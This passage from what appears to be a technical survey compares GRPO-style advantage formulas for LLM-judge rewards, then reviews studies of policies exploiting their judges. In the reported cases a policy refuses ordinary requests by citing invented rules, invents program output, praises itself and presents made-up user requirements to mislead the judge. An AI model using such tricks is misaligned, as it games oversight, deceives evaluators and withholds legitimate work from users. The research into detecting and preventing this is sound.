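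In the example, Dr. GRPO gives the 8s +0.375, the 9s +1.375 and the 2 −5.625. The gap between a 9 and an 8 is one point with or without the mistake. The mistake still lowers the mean, so the 8s still get positive advantages. Dr. GRPO also keeps trivial gaps small, since scores that differ by a hundredth of a point produce advantages of about a hundredth.

A drawback of Dr. GRPO is that the judge's scale matters again. The group's standard deviation is 2.18 with the mistaken 2 and 0.48 without it, so the mistake makes this group count about 4.5 times as much in the update, whereas under GRPO it would count the same. A prompt on which the judge gives only 7s and 8s also has less influence than one on which its scores range from 3 to 9. If a developer switches from scores out of 10 to scores out of 100, every advantage grows tenfold while the KL penalty stays the same, so the penalty becomes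 ten times weaker by comparison.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch cancels the choice of scale but keeps the differences between groups. In Li and colleagues' film recommender experiments, training on the fractional reward kept improving with a batch-level scale, but the usual scaling within each group worked better for their 2-billion-parameter model.

Other comparisons are just as mixed. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air to forecast events, with rewards based on the quality of the model's stated probabilities. Dividing by the standard deviation made those probabilities progressively worse, mostly by pushing them too close to 0 or 1, while the accuracy of the top forecast barely changed. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports that removing the division raised its main measure by 0.06 on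 average. But in a small test on school mathematics in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), two Dr. GRPO runs reached 52.9% and 54.4%, compared with 52.6% for standard GRPO. The difference between the methods was about as large as the difference between the two Dr. GRPO runs.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* plausibly reconciles such results by proposing that the division helps when the spread of rewards within a group reflects the task, and harms when most of the spread comes from something else. Either can happen with judge scores, and the harmful case becomes more likely late in training, when the responses are alike.

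### Discarding tied groups

*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps the standard deviation but discards any group whose responses are all right or all wrong, because such a group provides no training signal. It then samples more prompts until the batch is full. Adding this step to a run that already had DAPO's other changes raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42 to 50.

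With a judge, the equivalent of DAPO's rule is to discard groups in which all the scores are equal. The scores in the example group differ, so the rule keeps it, and DAPO gives it the same advantages as GRPO. The rule prevents wasted updates but doesn't reduce the effect of stray scores.

Discarding tied groups also takes more judge calls, because the judge has to score a group before the code can discard it. In the earlier example of eight equally good responses, 43% of groups tie, so filling a batch of 64 groups takes about 900 calls instead of 512. The scores in the remaining groups differ only because of noise. When a checker gives mixed scores, the group contains a real success and a real failure, but a judge may give different scores to equally good responses. Discarding ties therefore makes sense only if the remaining differences in the judge's scores mostly reflect real differences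 in quality.

### Three methods and one number

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows how the three methods are related when responses are scored only as right or wrong. Let σ be the standard deviation of the rewards in a group. Let D be the average gradient of the correct responses' log-probabilities minus that of the incorrect ones, which gives the direction that favours the correct responses.

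| Method | What it does with σ | Update from one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Divides by it | σ × D |
| Dr. GRPO | Leaves it out of the formula | σ² × D |
| DAPO | Divides by it and discards groups where it is 0 | σ × D for the remaining groups |

GRPO's update still contains σ even though GRPO divides the advantages by it. The division gives the advantages the same typical size in every group, but in a lopsided group most of that size belongs to one response. σ is 0.33 with one success in eight responses and 0.5 with four. If D is the same, four successes therefore move the policy 1.5 times as far as one success under GRPO and 2.3 times as far under Dr. GRPO.

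Bay and Yearick applied this to 215,608 mathematics problems, using the published success rates of Llama-3.1-8B. With eight responses per problem, 44% of groups would be all correct or all incorrect. They also ran a simulation with a separate one-parameter policy for each of 6,000 prompts. GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter of prompts to 0.99, while Dr. GRPO reached 0.88 in the same number of steps. DAPO learned fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples.

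The proof covers only two reward levels, but clustered judge scores often take only two values within a group. Under GRPO, a group of 8s and 9s behaves exactly like a pass/fail group. Widening the gap between the two levels from 1 point to c points leaves GRPO's update unchanged and makes Dr. GRPO's c times as large. The example group has three levels because of its stray 2, so the simple formula does not apply to it.

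### Advantages from ranks

Ranks remove the dependence on scale altogether. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, sort the responses by reward and use only their order:

A_i = 2 − 4(ρ_i − 1) / (G − 1)

Here ρ_i is the response's rank, with 1 as the best. For eight responses, the advantages run from +2 to −2 in equal steps of 0.57. A stray score of 2 has the same effect as a stray 7, because both put the response last.

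The formula assumes a strict order, and GOPO gives no rule for ties. In the example, the code would have to assign +2, +1.43 and +0.86 to the three 9s in an arbitrary order, and the four 8s would get values from +0.29 to −1.43. Eight equal scores would produce advantages from +2 to −2, even though the scores give no reason to prefer any response. Giving tied responses the average of their ranks fixes this. The 9s then get +1.43, the 8s −0.57 and the 2 −2, so the 8s have the correct sign again.

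The problem hardly arises in GOPO's experiments, because their rewards came from trained reward models, whose decimal scores almost never tie. But an LLM judge in *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) gave so many 0s and 9s that half of the pairs it scored were ties. When the same judge ranked the items directly, only 2.7% of pairs tied and its accuracy improved. Every format did little better than chance on pairs whose true values were nearly equal, though, so a ranking without ties still contains a lot of guesswork.

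Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on summarisation and chat, with eight responses per prompt. GPT-5 compared the GOPO and GRPO policies after equal numbers of steps. At the end of training, GOPO's win rate ranged from 49% to 59% across models, tasks and sampling temperatures, and averaged about 54%. GOPO also matched GRPO's best validation reward in roughly half the steps.

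Part of that speed may come from taking larger steps. For a group of G responses, GOPO's advantages have a mean square of 4(G + 1) / (3(G − 1)), which is 1.71 for eight responses, while GRPO's is always 1. Choi and colleagues derive this ratio and observe that GOPO's policies drift from the reference model faster. GOPO's policy has therefore moved further than GRPO's after the same number of steps, and raising GRPO's learning rate might close some of the gap.

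Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, describe a similar method called RLRR (Reinforcement Learning with Relative Rewards). For open-ended tasks, it converts each rank into a reward between 0 and 1 and then applies GRPO's usual formula:

r_i = (ρ_max − ρ_i) / (ρ_max − 1)

ρ_max is the lowest rank in the group. If tied responses share a rank, the example's 9s, 8s and 2 get rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and advantages of +1.13, −0.38 and −1.89.

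Niu and colleagues justify ranks on the grounds that a trained reward model's scores have no upper or lower limit, so one extreme score can dominate the mean and standard deviation. This argument is weaker for an LLM judge, whose scores have limits. But as the example shows, one score can still distort the rest on a scale from 1 to 10, and the even spacing of ranks helps reduce that distortion.

Qwen3-1.7B scored 70.1 before training on WritingBench, a test of writing in several fields. Training it on scores from each of two reward models raised this to 72.9 and 73.1, and converting the same scores to ranks gave 73.6 and 74.7. Using a third reward model, which Niu and colleagues trained to rank four responses together, gave 81.3. As with Pref-GRPO, changing the reward model helped much more than changing the form of the reward.

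A test on mathematics raises more doubt about where RLRR's gains come from. A program checked the answers, and RLRR used ranks to separate responses that were equally correct. Average accuracy was 36.3% with GRPO and 38.0% with RLRR. When Niu and colleagues ranked correct answers above incorrect ones but otherwise shuffled the order, accuracy was still 37.5%, so about 70% of the gain needed no information about quality beyond the answer check. RLRR almost eliminates penalties for correct answers, which may explain part of this gain. In a separate comparison with 16 responses per prompt, GRPO and RLRR both averaged 55.4%.

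### Splitting the score into thresholds

ODRPO, from Patel and colleagues, keeps more of the judge's information than a ranking does. It treats a score from 1 to 10 as the answers to ten yes/no questions: did the response score at least 1, at least 2, and so on. For each threshold k, a response gets a 1 if it passes and a 0 if it fails. The code applies GRPO's formula to these marks and adds up the results:

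A_i = Σ_k w_k (pass_i,k − μ_k) / σ_k

Here μ_k is the share of the group that passes threshold k, σ_k is the standard deviation of the marks, and w_k is a weight. A threshold contributes nothing if the whole group passes it or the whole group fails it. The next table applies the formula to the example with every weight set to 1.

| Threshold | Responses that pass | Advantage for passing | Advantage for failing |
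|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 8 | 0 | – |
| Each from 3 to 8 | 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 9 | 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 10 | 0 | – | 0 |

A response scored 9 passes the six thresholds from 3 to 8 and the one at 9, so it gets 6 × 0.38 + 1.29, or 3.56. A response scored 8 gets 1.49, and the one scored 2 gets −16.65.

Patel and colleagues say that this structure confines the judge's noise to a few thresholds, which is partly true. At threshold 9, the last response fails whether its score is 8 or 2, so the gap between a 9 and an 8 is 2.07 with or without the mistake. An error of one point affects only one threshold, but an error of six points affects six. At each of those six, the response is the only one that fails, so it receives the largest penalty the formula allows.

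The weights are meant to correct this. Patel and colleagues propose two versions:

Gini: w_k = √k × (0.1 + 4μ_k(1 − μ_k))

Gini-Median: w_k = √k × (0.1 + 4μ_k(1 − μ_k) × e^(−max(M − k, 0)/2))

The term 4μ_k(1 − μ_k) is 1 when half the group passes and falls towards 0 as the share passing nears all or none, so thresholds that split the group unevenly get less weight. The factor √k gives more weight to high thresholds. In the second version, M is the group's median score, and the weight drops quickly for thresholds below it.

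The next table shows each set of advantages rescaled to a root mean square of 1, so that the formulas can be compared. The last column is the gap in advantage between a 9 and an 8, divided by the gap between an 8 and the stray 2.

| Formula | The 9s | The 8s | The 2 | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +0.63 | +0.17 | −2.59 | 0.17 |
| Thresholds, unweighted | +0.56 | +0.23 | −2.62 | 0.11 |
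| Thresholds, Gini | +0.77 | +0.05 | −2.49 | 0.28 |
| Thresholds, Gini-Median | +0.95 | −0.15 | −2.28 | 0.52 |

The weights limit the stray score's effect, while the thresholds alone make its relative effect slightly worse than in GRPO. Only Gini-Median gives the 8s a negative advantage again, and that advantage is still far from the −0.77 they would get without the mistake.

The rescaling also hides that a stray score can make its group outweigh others in the batch, because ODRPO normalises the summed advantages across the whole batch, not within each group. Before that normalisation, the mistaken 2 makes the example group's advantages 6.4 times as large without weights, 2.9 times with Gini weights and 1.9 times with Gini-Median weights. GRPO keeps them the same size.

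No formula can distinguish a mistaken score of 2 from a deserved one, so a weight that reduces the effect of mistaken low scores also reduces the penalty for a response that really broke one of the judge's requirements.

### What ODRPO achieved

Patel and colleagues trained two policies, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, on UltraFeedback, using the same judge whose rankings they had measured as unsteady. They combined ODRPO with GRPO and with MaxRL, which divides by the mean. The table shows the average over three benchmarks.

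| Policy and base method | Without ODRPO | Gini | Gini-Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 46.9% | 47.5% | 48.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MaxRL | 44.5% | 45.8% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 44.2% | 44.8% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, MaxRL | 43.8% | 44.8% | 45.2% |

The averages rose by 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points, which are relative gains of 1.2% to 3.3%. Each gain is small enough to be due to chance, but all eight averages rose, which is better evidence than any single gain. Gemini models graded AlpacaEval and FACTS-grounding-v2, which tests whether answers stick to a source document, and scores on both rose in all eight comparisons. But on IFEval, where a program checks the answers, four scores rose, three fell and one stayed the same.

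The unweighted version is the most informative test. With Qwen2.5-7B and GRPO, it averaged 47.8%, better than plain GRPO and Gini weights but slightly worse than Gini-Median. Yet in the example, it handles a stray low score worse than GRPO. If its gain is real, it must come from something else, perhaps how ODRPO balances groups across the batch.

Patel and colleagues also report that ODRPO trained more stably than GRPO. GRPO's training reward crashed about 60% of the way through the data, probably because the policy collapsed, while the ODRPO runs kept improving. This is encouraging, but a single crash could have several causes, and the GRPO policy still had the best final average of the four baselines.

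### Whether GRPO has an objective

Many training methods have some quantity, such as the expected score, that every update is meant to increase. Patel and colleagues prove that GRPO has no such quantity in general once rewards have more than two levels, which gives a theoretical reason for its trouble with graded rewards.

In a group of two responses, GRPO gives the higher-scoring one an advantage of +1 and the other −1, whatever the gap between their scores. The advantages therefore differ by 2 whether the scores are 1 and 2, 2 and 3, or 1 and 3. If these differences came from a single underlying quantity, they would add up, and the difference between a 1 and a 3 would be 4. Because they don't, the policy has no single quantity to maximise, and where it ends up can depend on the path training takes.

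With thresholds, the differences do add up, because a 3 passes one more threshold than a 2 and two more than a 1. For large groups and GRPO-style normalisation, ODRPO without weights maximises

(2/π) Σ_m arcsin(√P_m)

where P_m is the probability that the policy's response scores at least m, the sum runs from 2 to 10, and the result is averaged over prompts.

Dr. GRPO passes the same test more simply, because differences between raw scores are always additive. Its objective is the expected judge score. GOPO fails the test for the same reason as GRPO: in a group of two, its advantages are always +2 and −2.

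It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Patel and colleagues calculate that GRPO's violation shrinks as groups get larger, and they acknowledge that Gini-Median weights and batch normalisation each break ODRPO's guarantee. Their experiments used batch normalisation, so the benchmark gains can't be evidence that a single objective helps.

### Weighting groups by an assumed error rate

If a developer knows how often the rewards are wrong, the formula can use that directly. Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting*, do this for mathematics problems, where a response can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Their method, S-GRPO, assumes that each pass/fail reward is wrong with the same probability p. If a share q of the group passes, the estimated true share is

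t = (q − p) / (1 − 2p)

with any result outside the range from 0 to 1 moved to the nearest end. S-GRPO then multiplies every advantage in the group by

w = (1 − 2p) √(t(1 − t)) / √(q(1 − q))

This weight brings the noisy advantages as close as possible, in squared error, to those that correct rewards would have produced.

S-GRPO handles only two reward levels, so the example needs a pass mark. With a pass mark of 5, seven of the eight responses pass. If p is 0.10, t is 0.97 and the weight is 0.42. If p is 0.15, t reaches 1 and the weight is 0, so S-GRPO treats the lone failure as an error and ignores the group. With a pass mark of 9, three responses pass, and the weight is 0.78 if p is 0.10 and 0.68 if p is 0.15. ODRPO's Gini weights are based on the same intuition, that an even split is more trustworthy than a lone exception, but they don't use an explicit error rate.

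When Shen and colleagues reversed 20% of rewards at random, GRPO learned nothing in the first 100 steps, while S-GRPO kept improving. The theory in *Rate or Fate?* predicts that this error rate slows learning without preventing it, so GRPO might have recovered in a longer run. Without added noise, S-GRPO averaged 56.0% on four mathematics benchmarks with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 51.5% for GRPO and a published 53.5% for Dr. GRPO.

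The formula assumes a single error rate p, which suits an LLM judge poorly. A judge's error rate differs between prompts, changes as the policy changes, and is rarely the same for good and bad responses. If the judge passes padded answers too often, a group split evenly between padded and concise answers would still get nearly full weight. A high p also gives little weight to groups in which the policy first succeeds on a hard prompt, because one success in eight responses looks the same as one judging error.

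### Normalising each criterion separately

When the judge scores several criteria, adding the scores before normalising loses information. Suppose it scores two responses on two pass/fail criteria, and the first response fails both. GRPO gives the second response an advantage of +1 whether it passes one criterion or both. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises each criterion within the group, adds the results, and then normalises across the batch. Before that last step, the second response gets +1 for passing one criterion and +2 for passing both.

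In experiments, GDPO beat GRPO on tool use, mathematics and programming. Simply removing the standard deviation from GRPO was not an adequate substitute on tool use, because the policy failed to learn the required format. Programs could check all of these rewards, but other projects have used GDPO with models as judges. *APE* (2026) uses it with a vision-language model that scores images on several criteria. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) combines a correctness reward with a judge's score from 1 to 5, weighted at 0.2. The code normalises the two parts separately, so the judge's part keeps about a fifth of the correctness reward's strength no matter how closely the judge's scores cluster.

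Normalising each criterion separately has a drawback when its scores barely vary. If seven responses get a 4 for tone and one gets a 5, the response with the 5 receives an advantage of 2.65 for tone alone, before any weighting. In a plain sum, that extra point might have made little difference beside larger gaps in accuracy. Separate normalisation therefore suits criteria that the judge scores reliably, and noisy criteria need a small weight.

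## How policies come to exploit the judge during training

Advantage formulas change how strongly a judge's scores affect training, but they don't change which responses the judge scores highly. If a judge overrates some feature of a response, a policy trained for long enough can learn to exploit it.

### Why random and systematic error end differently

If a judge overrates some feature, the policy can learn to produce that feature more often. The judge then makes more mistakes than it did at the start of training, even though the judge itself hasn't changed. The policy has no way to increase the judge's random errors.

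In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error on sums of decimal numbers, where a program can compute every correct answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps on a pass/fail reward that they corrupted in various ways.

| Error added to the reward | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes at a moderate rate | Rises more slowly, ends about as high |
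| Rejects correct answers in one common format | Rises more slowly, ends about as high |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Stops rising too early |
| Accepts any answer containing a certain conversational word | Stops rising too early |
| Accepts any answer containing a certain programming term | Collapses to nearly zero |

A reward that wrongly rejects good answers mostly slows training, because the policy can learn to avoid whatever triggers the rejection. In an extreme case, the reward rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to confuse the language detector, and both models kept improving at the math problems.

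Wrongly accepting bad answers is worse than wrongly rejecting good ones because the policy can earn the reward without doing the task. When the reward accepted answers that were only close to correct, almost every response passed by about step 50. Responses within each group then received the same reward, so the policy had nothing left to learn from.

The two trigger words had different effects because the policy answered differently when it used each one. With the conversational word, it added a friendly opening and still worked through the sum, whereas with the programming term it wrote code and invented the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by the average advantage that a correct reward would have given responses containing the trigger. If the trigger was common at the start and this average was negative, training collapsed. If the average was positive, accuracy levelled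 off too early. Rare triggers with a negative average tended to disappear.

The reward's error rate at the start of a run poorly predicted the quality of the final policy. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers the reward accepted, keeping only those above or only those below the correct answer. The reward made fewer errors at first, but the policy ended up worse.

A policy that learns to trigger false acceptances raises the grader's error rates. This limits an earlier result by Rad and colleagues, who assumed fixed error rates and predicted that a noisy grader merely slows learning if it passes good responses more often than bad ones. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports observations consistent with that prediction.

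### Signs of trouble in a run

The clearest warning is a training reward that keeps rising while an independent measure of quality falls. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas et al., 2026) reports this in both of its tasks, counselling and story writing. The reward for training a Qwen3.5 model came from trained reward models, and it rose throughout the 200 steps. Meanwhile, the Qwen model's score on a counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, and its score on a writing benchmark fell from 58.9 to 54.8.

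Someone watching only the training reward would see no reason to stop training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific questions, with a judge deciding which rubric criteria each response met. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, the reward it gave was highest at or near the last checkpoint, but scores from three stronger judges peaked around the middle of the run. On the separate HealthBench test, the medical policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

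Longer responses are another common sign of exploitation. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, responses became much longer and contained more factual claims, including more false ones. Length can also drop sharply if the judge accepts answers with almost no content, so a sudden change in either direction is a good reason to read the responses.

Responses often become less diverse too. In the counselling runs, the share of replies that began with the same word rose from almost none to about 60%. Nearly all of the stories ended up containing the same science-fiction word, whatever the prompt had asked for. Each response looks harmless on its own, so a developer who reads them one at a time can easily miss the pattern. Repetition also spread to the policy's private reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The share of reasoning texts that named the source website of the story prompts rose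 from 1% to 59%.

Scores may also cluster more tightly as training goes on. In *EvoRS*, Li and colleagues show that a fixed judge's scores for later responses fall within a narrower range. This can mean that the policy has become uniformly good, but it also makes random error and small biases a larger share of each update.

Other failures are abrupt. The judge's reward can crash, as in Patel and colleagues' GRPO run, or a visible defect can come to dominate the outputs, as in the image models whose pictures darkened while their scores rose. A sudden improvement can be just as suspicious. The clearest example comes from a study that at first seemed to have found a judge resistant to exploitation.

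### Judges that reason and judges that do not

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, by researchers at Meta and Yale, tests whether reasoning before scoring makes a judge harder to exploit. The researchers had a strong open model, gpt-oss-120b, score responses from 0 to 9 as a reference judge. This gave them about 164,000 examples for training smaller judges, all Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

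The judges without reasoning learned to output only the score. The reasoning judges also learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning, and were then trained with reinforcement learning to match its scores. Each small judge's expected scores then served as the reward for training policies with GRPO, starting from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, with eight responses per prompt. The reference judge scored the trained policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts. Runs lasted up to 1,200 steps, or about 120 hours, and the reasoning judges used as many GPUs as the policy.

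Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge exploited it. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while the reference judge's scores rose at first and then fell steeply. With a larger judge, the reference judge's scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell even with the 14-billion-parameter judge.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reference judge's scores kept rising. The next table compares several judges. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha between the small judge and the reference judge on existing responses, multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement.

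| Judge used in training | Agreement | Reference judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell after an early rise |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the reference judge | 89.7 | Fell after an early rise |
| 8B, reasoning, without imitating the reference judge | 86.0 | Fell after an early rise |
| 4B, reasoning, after imitating the reference judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |
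| 8B, reasoning, after imitating the reference judge | 89.3 | Kept rising |

A judge's agreement on existing responses does not predict whether policies will exploit it during training. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, but policies still exploited it, while the judge with the lowest agreement seemed to resist exploitation. The amount of reasoning also mattered. An 8-billion-parameter judge that reasoned for about 43 tokens led to worse exploitation than one that used about 200, and on average neither matched the judge that used about 980.

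The reference judge's scores rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then rose sharply. The researchers inspected 100 outputs from one Llama policy. In all of them, the policy refused an ordinary request by citing an invented rule and added text that presented the refusal as correct. The judge's prompt already included an instruction to mark down text written to win a high score. Even after the researchers rewrote the prompt to target this trick, the reference judge missed it.

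The rising scores were therefore no evidence of better answers. Imitating the reference judge's reasoning may have given the small judges its weaknesses along with its standards. A policy trained on a small judge could then learn to exploit weaknesses that the reference shared. This would explain why imitation was essential to the apparent success, although the study doesn't test the idea directly.

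The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The same Llama policy won 89.6% of these comparisons, a higher rate than much stronger models such as Gemini 2.5 achieved. On the benchmark's hard prompts, it won 39.1%. The policies trained from the two Qwen models did less well, so training does not always produce this result. Both misled judges date from 2025, and current ones may be harder to mislead, but the policy that misled them had only 8 billion parameters.

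Comparing responses in pairs did not prevent exploitation. The researchers trained 8-billion-parameter pairwise judges, with and without reasoning, and rewarded a Llama-3.1-8B policy with its win rate in the group. The non-reasoning judge chose the same response as the reference judge 90.0% of the time, and the reasoning judge 94.8%. The policy exploited the non-reasoning judge in the familiar way. With the reasoning judge, it learned to present extra requirements as if the user had set them, which made competing answers look incomplete. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, this policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, almost level with OpenAI's o3.

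The pairwise policy scored much higher on hard prompts, possibly because the benchmark, Arena-Hard, also compares answers in pairs. The pairwise judge was also larger than the pointwise one (8 billion parameters against 4 billion), so the results don't isolate the effect of pairwise judging.

Training with a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long on the same hardware, so the researchers tried only one starting policy and one size of judge.

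### Which flaw a policy finds first

A judge can have many flaws, and a policy may never stumble on most of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, start from the observation that training can reinforce an exploit only if the policy produces it and the judge then accepts it. They define a flaw's exposure as the expected number of rewarded examples per training step:

exposure = N × p × a

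An exploit's exposure is N × p × a, where N is the number of responses in a step, p is the share of the starting policy's responses that contain the exploit, and a is the share of those responses that the judge accepts. With 256 responses per step, an exploit that the policy produces 4% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of about 6.1. One that the policy produces 1% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of about 2.3. The policy should learn the first exploit, even though the judge is more vulnerable to the second.

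Lyu and colleagues used mathematics problems in their experiments. The judge decided whether the policy's answer matched a reference answer, while a hidden program recorded whether it was actually correct. They tracked 14 kinds of empty or manipulative answers that earlier research had found to mislead judges. Their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced such answers only 19 times in 174,760 responses. They therefore first fine-tuned it on data that contained each kind at a rate of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0%, and rotated the rates between runs. This let them vary how often the policy produced an exploit without changing how often the judge accepted it.

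In 36 GRPO runs of 300 steps each, using seven judges, the policy came to exploit the judge in 12. In all 12, the first flaw exploited was the one with the highest exposure, which is the policy's production rate multiplied by the judge's acceptance rate. It had the highest acceptance rate in six of these runs and the highest production rate in two. In five runs, it had the highest exposure without ranking first on either rate.

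Six further runs tested the rule on harder cases. Each starting policy had seen only two kinds of exploit, chosen so that exposure predicted one would take hold, while either acceptance or production alone predicted the other. The prediction from exposure was correct in all six runs. Doubling the exposure also about halved the number of steps before exploitation took hold, so exposure could be used to predict roughly when it would begin.

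Overall accuracy was again a poor predictor of whether the policy would exploit a judge. One judge classified 97.9% of ordinary answers correctly, and a related judge classified 93.3% correctly. In runs from the same starting policies on hard prompts, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in only one. The more accurate judge accepted two of the exploits much more often.

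The rule covers only the first exploit. Once that exploit fills most of a group, the group's average reward approaches the exploit's acceptance rate, and only something the judge accepts more often can earn a positive advantage. In several runs, another exploit with a higher acceptance rate later took over. The evidence is also limited to one small policy, 14 known kinds of exploit and artificially raised production rates. The 12 successes are not fully independent, because they share three starting checkpoints.

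### Hard prompts and graded scores

Exploitation occurred in 12 runs, all on hard prompts, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. It occurred in none of the 12 runs on easy prompts, which the original policy had solved five to seven times.

Group normalisation offers an explanation. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the responses to hard prompts and nearly two thirds of those to easy ones. Since a rare reward gets a larger advantage, an accepted exploit on a hard prompt received about 2.6 times the advantage it would have received on an easy one. The direction of the average update can differ as well. An exploit that the judge accepts half the time does better than ordinary responses on a hard prompt but worse than them on an easy one, where it loses ground. (The hard and easy problems also came from partly different collections,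 so difficulty may not be the only cause.)

These judges gave yes/no verdicts, and the result about hard prompts may not carry over to scores from 1 to 10. With a yes/no verdict, a correct answer already gets the highest reward, so an exploit cannot raise it. With graded scores, a good response that would get an 8 may get a 9 if it also flatters the reader. If the other seven responses in a group of eight all get an 8, that response receives the largest advantage possible for a group of that size. Easy prompts, where many good responses tie, could therefore help this kind of exploit spread.

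The idea behind exposure should carry over with one change. The policy still has to produce the feature before training can reinforce it, but the judge's acceptance rate is replaced by how often, and how far, the feature raises a response's score above the others in its group. Lyu and colleagues did not test this version.

The closest evidence on graded scores comes from Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on rubric scores and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. They recorded the original score and the bonus separately, so they could see when the policy began to optimize for the bonus, which happened in six of eight runs.

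| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio early in training | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | A particular layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Medical questions | Good wishes | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

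The odds ratio is above 1 if the feature was more common in good responses than in poor ones during the first 60 steps. Within each task, exploitation began sooner in runs with a higher ratio. This fits the idea that a feature earning a graded bonus spreads by appearing in good answers, whereas the exploits in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* replaced the answer altogether. Six runs is a small sample, though. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two remaining runs showed no exploitation because the policy rarely produced the feature.

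The damage depended on which feature the bonus rewarded. Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training. It scored 47.4 after training without a bonus, 43.2 after training with the bonus for good wishes, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

Varying the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 barely changed how fast a feature spread once exploitation had begun. The layout took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of high-scoring responses at every bonus size. Wang and colleagues attribute this slow spread to difficulty, since Qwen3-4B produced the layout only 66% of the time when asked for it directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Group normalisation may help explain why the bonus size mattered so little, because it cancels the size of a bonus that accounts for most of the reward differences within a group. If so, a developer can't assume that a mild bias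 in the judge will have a mild effect.

### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty did not stop exploitation in the reasoning-judge study. The researchers trained a Llama policy against the non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters, using penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The reference judge's scores showed the same pattern of exploitation at every weight. The penalty applies equally whether the policy moves towards better answers or towards an exploit.

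Stopping training once the policy starts to exploit the reward model may work better than a KL penalty. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a detector of exploitation to decide when to stop training with an ordinary reward model. The policy had a higher win rate than one trained to the end with a KL penalty. The test used Llama2-7B, with GPT-4 as the evaluator, so the setup is quite different from current systems.

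Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that needs no other judge. They put the rubric into the policy's own prompt, let the policy write responses, and measure how much less probable those responses become when the rubric is removed. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to write the same kind of responses without the rubric. Across four runs, the signal correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the scores from three stronger judges and peaked within 100 steps of them. A developer could therefore stop training near the best checkpoint without running the stronger judges. However, the signal depends on the rubric, so it cannot measure anything the rubric leaves out.

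A language model can also look for exploitation in the training logs. Wang and colleagues gave an agent the prompts, responses, scores and rubrics from their six exploited runs, but not the separate record of the bonus. By comparing early responses with late ones, the agent located the start of exploitation to within 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that read each step separately missed it in three of the six runs. All six runs contained exploitation, so they don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

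### Stronger judges and held-out judges

A stronger judge gives the policy fewer mistakes to exploit. Mahmoud and colleagues measured this with a held-out panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which scored the policy but were never used to train it. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to count as met and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

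| Training judge | Medical questions | Scientific questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

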